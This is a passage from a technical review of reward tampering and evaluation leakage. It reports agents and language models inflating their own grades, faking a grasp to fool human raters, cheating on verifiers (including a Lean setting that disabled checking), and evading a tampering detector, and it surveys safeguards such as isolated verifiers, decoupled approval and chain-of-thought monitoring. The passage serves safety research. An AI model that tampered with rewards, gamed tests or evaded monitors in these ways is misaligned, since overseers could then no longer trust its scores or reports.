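An agent that does one honest step first earns at most

r + γ / (1 − γ).

The difference is at least 1 − r, so the honest step always scores lower. Metoyer's button doesn't meet the proof's conditions, because after the first press it can only restore what the agent has since lost. A self-assigned grade meets them, since the model can give itself full marks every time.

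Llama-3.1-8B did roughly that on the summaries. In the Selfgrade condition, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in Control. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 in Selfgrade and 0.55 in Honest, where the grade had no effect on the reward. So more than half of the inflation was present without an incentive, and linking the grade to the reward accounts for the remaining 0.37 or so. Inflation in Selfgrade was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20. In Honest, it was close to zero or negative for film reviews and arithmetic, where right and wrong answers are clear.

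Low accuracy is less informative than inflation in this experiment. The reward in the Selfgrade condition doesn't depend on the answer, so training gives the model no reason to write either good or bad summaries. Mistral-7B still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that more capable models may treat honest work and tampering as two sources of reward that add up. But only the grade earned reward here, so Mistral-7B may have kept an ability it had before training.

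The model also does not perceive the grade. The experiment shows what can happen when an agent writes the reward input, but it provides little evidence about agents that change their own senses.

### The noisy television

The idea that an agent can get stuck on a worthless source of reward is much older than these experiments. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces one version to 1991, when Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for observations it fails to predict. Such an agent can keep watching noise indefinitely, as happened in the *AIXIjs* demonstration. An early remedy was to reward only a decrease in prediction error over time, because predictions of noise don't improve.

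Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, turned this thought experiment into a real one. Their agent started in one room of a nine-room maze and earned a reward only in the room furthest away. With that reward alone, it never found the goal. They then added a curiosity reward,

‖predicted features − actual features‖²,

where the features are a network's summary of the next observation. With curiosity, the agent usually learned to reach the goal every time.

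Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning became drastically slower, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. This happened even with a form of curiosity that is supposed to exclude noise by responding only to things the agent can influence, because the agent could change the channel.

The flaw here is in the reward, which counts noise as discovery. The agent doesn't tamper with its observations, because the television really does show what the agent sees. This case belongs with the others because the evaluator scores the agent's own observations, and the agent can fill them with whatever earns a high reward.

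### A grasp that only looked real

In the best-known case with a human evaluator, nobody planned a way to cheat. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents without a written reward function. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A network then learned to predict a reward for each moment so that

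P(a person prefers clip 1) = exp(R_1) / (exp(R_1) + exp(R_2)),

where R_1 and R_2 are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. The agent learned to maximize the predicted reward while people continued to judge new clips.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it held its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. The researchers solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene that helped people judge depth.

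The viewpoint was enough to fool the evaluators, because a flat image doesn't show whether a hand is around an object or in front of it. The images were accurate, and the robot neither altered the camera nor needed to understand people. Evaluators presumably preferred clips that seemed to show a grasp, so the network predicted more reward for them and training made the movement more common. A real grasp would have looked much the same and received about as much reward, so the robot probably learned the false one because it was easier.

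This case is hard to classify under the earlier definitions. The robot stayed within the intended range, because the designers wanted it to move its hand freely, including in front of the camera. But as with the picture taped to the lens, the image no longer depended on what the evaluator wanted to know. OpenAI gives no figures, so the example shows that this can happen but not how often.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) reduces the problem to a grid of four squares with a movable hand and a fixed button. The evaluator sees only a projection of the grid, so a hand that is only in line with the button can appear to be on it.

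### Shared channels and best policies

| Experiment | What the evaluator reads | Best policy for the observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leike and colleagues, garden | The agent's own view | Stay on the bucket |
| *Satisfied, Not Solving* | The needs, which the agent also reads | Press once or twice and solve the maze |
| Africa and Ting, Selfgrade | A grade that the model writes | Always give full marks |
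| Burda and colleagues, television | The agent's own observations, plus the goal | Not calculated |
| OpenAI, robot hand | Video clips, judged by people | Probably any grasp that looks real |

The gardener and Metoyer's agents both share a channel with their evaluator, but only the gardener gets the most reward by abandoning its task. A better learning algorithm should therefore lead the gardener to find the bucket sooner and stay there more reliably, whereas in Metoyer's mazes it should make agents more likely to escape the trap and solve the task.

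A low hidden reward can mean either that an agent found an exploit or that it failed to learn. Researchers can tell which by comparing the agent's observed reward with the maximum it could have received. Osei's robot came close to the maximum. Metoyer's agents received less than half the reward available from a good route, which is a sign that they had failed to learn.

### Who supplies the route

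In all of these experiments except the one with the robot hand, researchers built the tampering route themselves. They put the bucket in the garden, connected the button to the needs and made the model's grade its reward. The results are good evidence of what a learner can do once a route exists, but they don't show how often an optimizer that designs an agent's senses would create one.

A few studies come closer to the case this report covers. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), a follow-up to Metoyer's work, an outer search chose the agent's internal rewards. With the reward it found, all 20 DoorKey runs succeeded, and the reward also helped in a maze that the search had never used. When the agent also had a free reset action, only 4 of 20 DoorKey runs succeeded. An optimizer selected the reward in this study, but the reset action was again added deliberately, and the search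 did not include the agent's sensors.

*Thinking with Cameras* (2026) trains a model to choose viewpoints in surveillance video. One part of its reward checks the final answer, and another scores the quality of the views the model obtained. The model therefore selects some of the data used to compute its reward, without needing a special action for tampering. If the quality score favoured clear images over relevant ones, the model could increase its reward by choosing clear but useless views. But the work is meant to improve video understanding, not to test this possibility.

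By contrast, Malczyk and colleagues calculate the drone's coverage bonus from a global map that the policy never receives. The drone's camera still affects which parts of the map fill in, but the drone can earn the bonus only by observing previously unmapped space.

Software agents may give an optimizer more room to create its own ways of altering what the reward reads. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examines agents that rewrite their own harness. Later versions inherit these changes, so a change that corrupts the evaluation can persist and build on others. Rewriting the harness resembles selecting sensors in an outer loop, but the edits may also change the code that measures success.

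The first Sussex experiment is still the closest match for physical sensors, because its score included the brightness that the robot's evolved eyes recorded. But Cliff and colleagues were trying to evolve useful vision, and they did not measure how much of the score came from the eye angles and how much from the robot's movement. Someone could test this by holding the robot's path fixed and varying only the eye angles.

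## Safeguards that keep the evaluator's signals out of optimization

The Sussex group protected its score by using the robot's true position instead of the brightness that its eyes recorded. But an evaluator's signals can leak into optimization in three ways:

- The agent alters the reward input, as the gardener does by putting a bucket over its head.
- The agent senses the evaluator, as the cleaning robot does when it detects the inspector and cleans only for inspections.
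- The outer loop selects designs on results that the designers meant only as a check. Suppose engineers set aside one room for testing their finished robot, then try a hundred camera positions in that room and keep the best. The robot has done nothing improper, but its score in that room is no longer a fair estimate of how it will do elsewhere.

A safeguard against one leak may do nothing about another. For instance, locking away the computer that calculates the score doesn't stop the robot from hearing the inspector arrive.

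### Computing the reward out of the agent's reach

The most direct protection against altered inputs is to compute the reward from data the agent can't change. This is easy in a simulator, because the program stores the position of every object. It is harder when the agent works on a computer, because its commands may be able to change the files that the tests read.

*Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the agent works in a sealed container and can act only through paths that the software records. A separate program, which the agent can't reach, adds a cryptographic signature to each command before it takes effect, so later changes to the record can be detected. After the episode, a verifier with no network connection computes the reward from the signed record and the final state of the task's services. It ignores the agent's account of its work. It also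 ignores the wording of commands, because an agent can reword a forbidden command without changing its effect.

Before release, each grader must pass a test in which it gives full marks to honest solutions and zero to scripted cheats. Ghosh provides 40 such cheats.

In one task, the agent had to replace a leaked key without opening other services' secrets. Three Claude models opened a forbidden file in 11 of 24 episodes. A grader that read only the final state would have missed this, but the record showed that each time the cause was a search of the whole repository for the leaked key. When Ghosh restated the rule at that step and explained that filtering the search results did not make the search acceptable, the count fell to 0 of 24. Across 127 episodes on eight hardened tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 never took a shortcut that a grader would have rewarded. But the models were not learning from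 these rewards, so the results don't show what models might find after long training against the same graders.

Isolation can't be complete, because the agent's work has to reach the evaluator somehow. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) examined 419 episodes of cheating on benchmarks for language-model agents and worked out which ones various kinds of isolation would have prevented. For four kinds of weakness, including hidden answers that the agent could read and trusted files that it could change, running the verifier in a separate environment would have blocked that way of cheating in 82 to 95% of the affected tasks.

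Isolating the verifier would not have prevented two other kinds of failure, in which the system gives the reward even when a check breaks down, or the check doesn't capture the task. In one episode, the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and submitted a file with a setting that disabled part of the checking. The isolated verifier rebuilt the project exactly as submitted and gave it full marks.

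### Isolation against stronger agents

Those percentages describe cheats that had already happened, and an agent blocked from one cheat can look for another. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested this by having strong models try to cheat on 102 command-line tasks. They first moved each verifier into its own workspace, which received only the files the agent was supposed to produce. A weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, then repeatedly attacked the verifiers and fixed the flaws it found, while automatic checks confirmed that honest solutions still passed. The table gives the share of attempts in which a model earned full marks by cheating.

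| Model | Could it read the verifier's code? | Original | Separate workspace | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | No | 43.5% | 19.9% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Yes | 82.4% | 89.9% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 23.2% | 19.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 83.3% | 78.4% | 40.2% |

When the models could not read the code, separation more than halved the rate of successful cheating for two of the three, and the repairs reduced it further. Separation alone had almost no effect on a model that could read the code. Even after the repairs, Claude Opus 5 cheated successfully in most attempts.

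Isolation is also difficult when the agent has to interact with its evaluator to do its job. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. A company can keep a robot away from the machine that calculates its reward, but an assistant has to talk to its user, and what it says may change the ratings.

Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to keep working indefinitely as agents improve, because a capable enough agent may get around most defences. They propose instead to remove the agent's reason to tamper. If the agent gains nothing by tampering, its skill at getting around defences doesn't matter for this problem.

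### Rewards based on history or beliefs

A history-based reward depends on the full record of actions and observations, not only the latest observation. In the diamond world, that record includes the agent's step onto the tile that adds the fakes. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable reward of this kind exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. The history shows whether the agent has followed that policy so far, so the function can give reward only while it has. In the diamond world, it would reward only the honest route.

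Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a designer who already knows the right policy could just install it. A useful reward has to recognize a completed task however the agent completed it, and the argument includes no method for writing one. The history must also be accurate, because an agent that can delete entries from the record could delete the evidence. This is why Ghosh's verifier reads only signed records.

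A belief-based reward instead depends on what the agent believes about the world. In Hibbard's (2013) summary of the idea in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, an agent that tapes a picture of a diamond to its lens knows that it is only a picture. Its estimate of the number of diamonds doesn't change, so neither does its reward. Hibbard compares this to his own reasons for not becoming addicted to methamphetamine. Using his model of the world, he predicts that addiction would stop him caring about his health and his wife, and he cares about them now.

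According to Everitt and colleagues, the idea works only under certain conditions:

- The agent must have no reason to change its own world model. This holds if the reward function is fixed, the model affects the world only through the agent's actions, and the agent plans as if it will always use its present model.
- The reward function must read the beliefs correctly. One model might store 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 instead of state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and another might store it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first would encourage the opposite behaviour with the second.
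- The agent's observations must sometimes reveal whether the task is done, since beliefs can't contain information that the history lacks.

The diamond world provides the necessary observations because the agent's view is accurate at first and the agent can clear the fakes later. Reading the agent's beliefs correctly is likely to be harder when an optimizer also changes the agent's senses. A new sensor requires retraining the world model, and the retrained model may store the same belief in a different form. The designer would have to recheck the reward function after every sensor change.

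Hibbard accepts that the agent needs an accurate model but replies that agents without one will have simpler problems. For example, a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer is in danger whatever their motives. Neither Hibbard nor Everitt and colleagues tested belief-based rewards on trained agents, so the case for these rewards remains theoretical.

### Asking about one action while taking another

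*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) keeps a reward signal that the agent can alter but changes how the agent learns from it. A supervisor scores individual actions, taking their long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to choose the highest-scoring action at each step.

One way to protect these scores is to have the agent describe an action and wait for the supervisor's score before taking it. The action then can't affect its own score, but a person has to approve every step in real time. Decoupled approval avoids the wait. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It takes one, asks the supervisor about the other and learns only from the answer.

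Suppose an agent can either work, which the supervisor scores at 1, or tamper, which the supervisor scores at 0. Tampering also adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives, and the agent currently does each half the time. If the agent asks for a score on the action it takes, working gets 1 and tampering gets 10, so training favours tampering. If it instead asks about an independently drawn action, it tampers half the time whichever action it asks about, so the average score is 1 + 5 = 6 for working and 0 + 5 = 5 for tampering. Working averages 1 more than tampering however often the agent tampers.

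The general argument uses the average change that training makes to the policy. Let k be the action the agent asks about, δ its honest score and c the amount that tampering adds. The term ∇log π(k) is the direction that makes k more likely. Then

E[(δ + c) · ∇log π(k)] = E[δ · ∇log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k)].

The last factor is always zero because the action probabilities must still add up to 1. Tampering therefore has no effect on the average change. We can separate c from ∇log π(k) only because the agent draws the two actions independently.

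The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount whatever the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings, because some tampering might raise the score only for questions about that same tampering. In the example, if the extra 10 applied only to questions about tampering, the average answer for tampering would be 10 times the probability of tampering, which exceeds the honest score of 1 once the agent tampers more than 10% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect the method can still work when such tampering is rare enough, but have not proved it.

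Decoupled approval was tested in REALab, a set of simulated 3D rooms where an agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. The agent's feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks on the floor, so the agent can change it by moving a block. REALab measures the true score separately and never shows it to the agent. The table shows how agents behaved after training with Q-learning, which estimates a score for each action, or a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly.

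| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with a reward the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

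The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% rate is probably a fair estimate of how often agents disturb them by accident. Decoupled approval with a policy gradient matched that rate.

Much of the improvement came from approval itself, because an agent that considers only the next step has no reason to cross the room for a block, though it will grab one it passes. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by more than half with both methods.

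These are the best experimental results for any method that removes the incentive, but they depend on a very good supervisor. The approval scores came from a network that had already learned the task from the true reward. A human supervisor would have to judge actions the agent never took, which is harder, and training ran for about 100 million steps.

### Charging for tampering

A designer who can recognize tampering can also penalize it. *Satisfied, Not Solving* tested this by penalizing each press of the button that resets an agent's artificial needs. Without a penalty, 1 of 20 runs learned to solve the maze. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 3 of 20 did, and with a penalty of 0.1 or 1, all 20 did.

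Metoyer had calculated for a simplified maze that pressing the button stops being worthwhile when the penalty exceeds about 0.0114 per press. A penalty of 0.01 is just below that threshold, and 0.1 is well above it. The threshold in the full maze may be higher, because the calculation left out one of the three needs. Metoyer tested no penalties between 0.01 and 0.1. Even at 0.1, agents in 7 of the 20 runs pressed the button at least once per episode on average, and learning was slower than in mazes without a working button.

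The penalty was easy to apply because tampering was always the same known action. In REALab, Uesato and colleagues had to train a network to recognize it. The network detected every episode of tampering by a standard agent it had not seen before. But when they trained a new agent with a penalty based on this detector, the agent found a way to move the blocks undetected, and it tampered this way in 46% of episodes. A penalty can discourage known forms of tampering, but it also gives an agent an incentive to find new ones.

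Decoupled approval doesn't have this weakness, because its supervisor doesn't need to recognize tampering. That supports the view that removing the incentive to tamper is more robust than building a barrier against it. But the proofs have assumptions too, and a more capable agent might be better at finding tampering that violates them. Agents may also have reasons to tamper other than reward. Africa and Ting caution that a more aware model might inflate its grades to influence whether its developers deploy it, even when those grades don't set its reward. Isolation limits what such a model can do even if the designer has misjudged its goals, so it makes sense to use isolation and decoupled approval together.

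### Limiting what the agent can sense

None of these methods stops an agent from detecting the evaluator and behaving well only during evaluation. The simplest protection is to restrict the outer loop to a list of permitted sensors. The Sussex search, for example, could change the robot's eyes but could not have added a sensor for detecting the evaluator.

A list of permitted sensors assumes that the designer knows what the system can sense, and the evolved radio shows that this assumption can be wrong. Even a permitted sensor can carry unwanted information. If a designer leaves out the inspector detector but allows a microphone for navigation, the robot could learn to recognize the inspector's footsteps. The designer therefore also needs a list of facts that the agent must not be able to infer from its permitted sensors.

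Designers can also withhold privileged information from the policy, as Gökbakan and colleagues did with the attention mask that kept the true map from their quadruped's policy. For software agents, this information includes the verifier's files. Zheng and colleagues found that hiding those files until the agent had finished would have prevented most of the cheating that relied on hidden information. In an experiment by Zeng and colleagues that kept verifiers in a separate workspace, Claude Opus 5 cheated successfully in 30% of attempts without access to the verifiers' code and 96% with access.

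Hidden information may still be available elsewhere. In one episode that Zheng and colleagues describe, the agent found the task's source files online and downloaded the answers. A model may also guess how its evaluator works. OpenAI found that during some of their reinforcement learning, o3 and newer models increasingly reasoned about how their environment was graded or overseen.

If designers can't stop an agent from sensing the evaluator, they can try to make tests look like ordinary use. An agent that can't tell the two apart can't save its good behaviour for tests. This helped with Ofria's digital organisms but didn't solve the problem, because some then passed the test by chance. The approach also requires designers to know what ordinary use will look like. They can look for remaining differences by training a simple classifier to separate test inputs from real ones, since an agent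 might be able to separate them if the classifier can.

### Removing one input at a time

A designer can also check which inputs a trained policy relies on. One method, called ablation, replaces a single input with readings from unrelated episodes and leaves the others unchanged. If the reward changes but performance on the task does not, that input may be giving the agent information about the evaluator.

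Two versions of the cleaning robot show why the reward alone is not enough. The honest robot uses its camera to find dirt, and half of its rooms start out dirty. The dishonest robot uses its microphone to detect the inspector, who visits half of its rooms, all of which start out dirty. Scrambling the honest robot's camera or the dishonest robot's microphone makes that robot clean half of its rooms at random. The honest robot then leaves 75% of its rooms clean, because half needed no cleaning, while the dishonest robot leaves 50% clean.

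| Input | Reward before | Reward after | Rooms left clean before | Rooms left clean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest robot's camera (half the rooms start dirty) | 0.85 | 0.60 | 100% | 75% |
| Dishonest robot's microphone (all the rooms start dirty) | 0.85 | 0.60 | 50% | 50% |

Both robots lose 0.25 of their reward, so the designer can't tell them apart by that number. But the share of rooms that end up clean falls only when the camera is scrambled, not the microphone. Only this hidden score shows that the robot was using the microphone to avoid work.

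Ablation can miss a policy's reliance on an input when another input carries the same information. If the robot can both hear and see the inspector, removing only one signal may not change its behaviour, so the designer also has to test removing both. Scrambling inputs can also produce combinations that never occur in practice, such as the sound of footsteps in an empty building, and the policy's reaction to them may reveal little about its normal behaviour.

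### When the check becomes a target

Leaks through selection can happen even if the agent can neither alter nor sense the evaluator. Suppose an outer loop tests 100 designs that each have a true score of 70, and the test adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 100 random draws lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the winner scores about 75, roughly 5 points more than its true score.

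The overstatement would be about 3 points with 10 designs and about 6.5 with 1,000. Testing each design four times and averaging the results would halve the noise and therefore the overstatement.

In practice, some designs are better than others. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner will appear about 5.6 points above average but will really be about 1.1 above, so most of its apparent advantage is luck.

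Held-out evaluation solves this by scoring the winner on tests that weren't used to choose it. The winner's luck on the first tests doesn't carry over, so its average score on the held-out tests is 70. But the held-out tests become less useful as a check each time designers use them to choose. If the designers run their ten best designs on the held-out tests and keep the highest scorer, its score will again be about 3 points too high.

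The same thing can happen with flaws in a test, which don't average out like noise. A camera angle might suit the lighting in the test room and nowhere else. Anthropic reports a related result for language models on its Alignment Science Blog. Training a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of the company's misalignment tests lowered its measured rate of misalignment on that test but not on held-out tests. Here the developers trained on material like the test instead of selecting designs with it, but in both cases the score improved more than the behaviour it was supposed to measure.

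Designers can protect held-out tests in several ways:

- They can write fresh tests for each round. This works as long as the new tests measure the same thing and don't share the old ones' flaws. It is also expensive, so developers have a reason to keep good tests private. Ghosh published three tasks and held back eighteen. Each published copy contains a unique marker string, so that developers can find it and remove it from training data, if they look for it.
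- They can limit queries. If a search receives only three yes-or-no answers from the held-out tests, those answers can lead it to at most eight different final designs. With the noise in the example, the overstatement can't then exceed about 2.8 points. The limit fails if several teams use the same tests and nobody counts their queries together.
- They can save a final test and use it once, after all choices are complete. This gives the cleanest estimate, but only if the designers accept the result. If the robot fails and they change it and repeat the test, the test has become part of the search.

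### What AI developers report

One of the most important checks on a language model is a monitor that reads its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains that this can be far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions and answers, but that researchers worry it may be fragile to changes in training. Optimizing a model against a monitor can weaken the monitor.

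OpenAI's stated policy is therefore not to grade chains of thought directly when it trains reasoning models. In 2026, the company disclosed that a new automated check had found accidental grading in some training runs, including runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, considers OpenAI's evidence that the accident did not damage monitorability and mostly agrees with the company's analysis.

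The same review notes that Anthropic had also accidentally graded chains of thought, in 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes for models including Claude Mythos and Opus 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* adds that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on monitoring this reasoning. The post, written before OpenAI found its own mistake, also praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. Outsiders evidently can't tell from a finished model whether its reasoning was kept out of training, and a company may not notice a failure without an automated check.

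Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has a separate section on a broader problem, the risk that tests influence training through "contamination or 'Goodharting'". Contamination is test material getting into the training data, and Goodharting is optimizing a measure until it no longer tracks what it was meant to measure.

### Safeguards and optimized sensors

Most direct tests of these safeguards involved agents with fixed senses. The REALab agents always had the same first-person view, and Metoyer's agents always saw a seven-by-seven window. In the table, "used" means researchers optimized sensors, or where to point them, with the safeguard in place, but did not test whether it stopped the leak.

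| Safeguard | Leak | Tested while sensors were being optimized? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from data the agent can't reach | Altered input | Partly: the Sussex group compared two scoring rules; used for later evolved eyes |
| History-based reward | Altered input | No |
| Belief-based reward | Altered input | No |
| Decoupled approval | Altered input | No |
| Price on tampering | Altered input | No |
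| List of permitted sensors | Sensed evaluator | Used for the Sussex robot and the hexapod |
| Withheld privileged information | Sensed evaluator | Partly: the quadruped trained with and without the true map, but this tested its gaze, not cheating |
| Tests that resemble use | Sensed evaluator | No |
| Ablation of each input | Sensed evaluator | No |
| Held-out tests | Selection on the check | Used for the quadruped, on new layouts |
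| Fresh tests for each round | Selection on the check | No |
| Limited queries | Selection on the check | No |
| Final test used once | Selection on the check | No |
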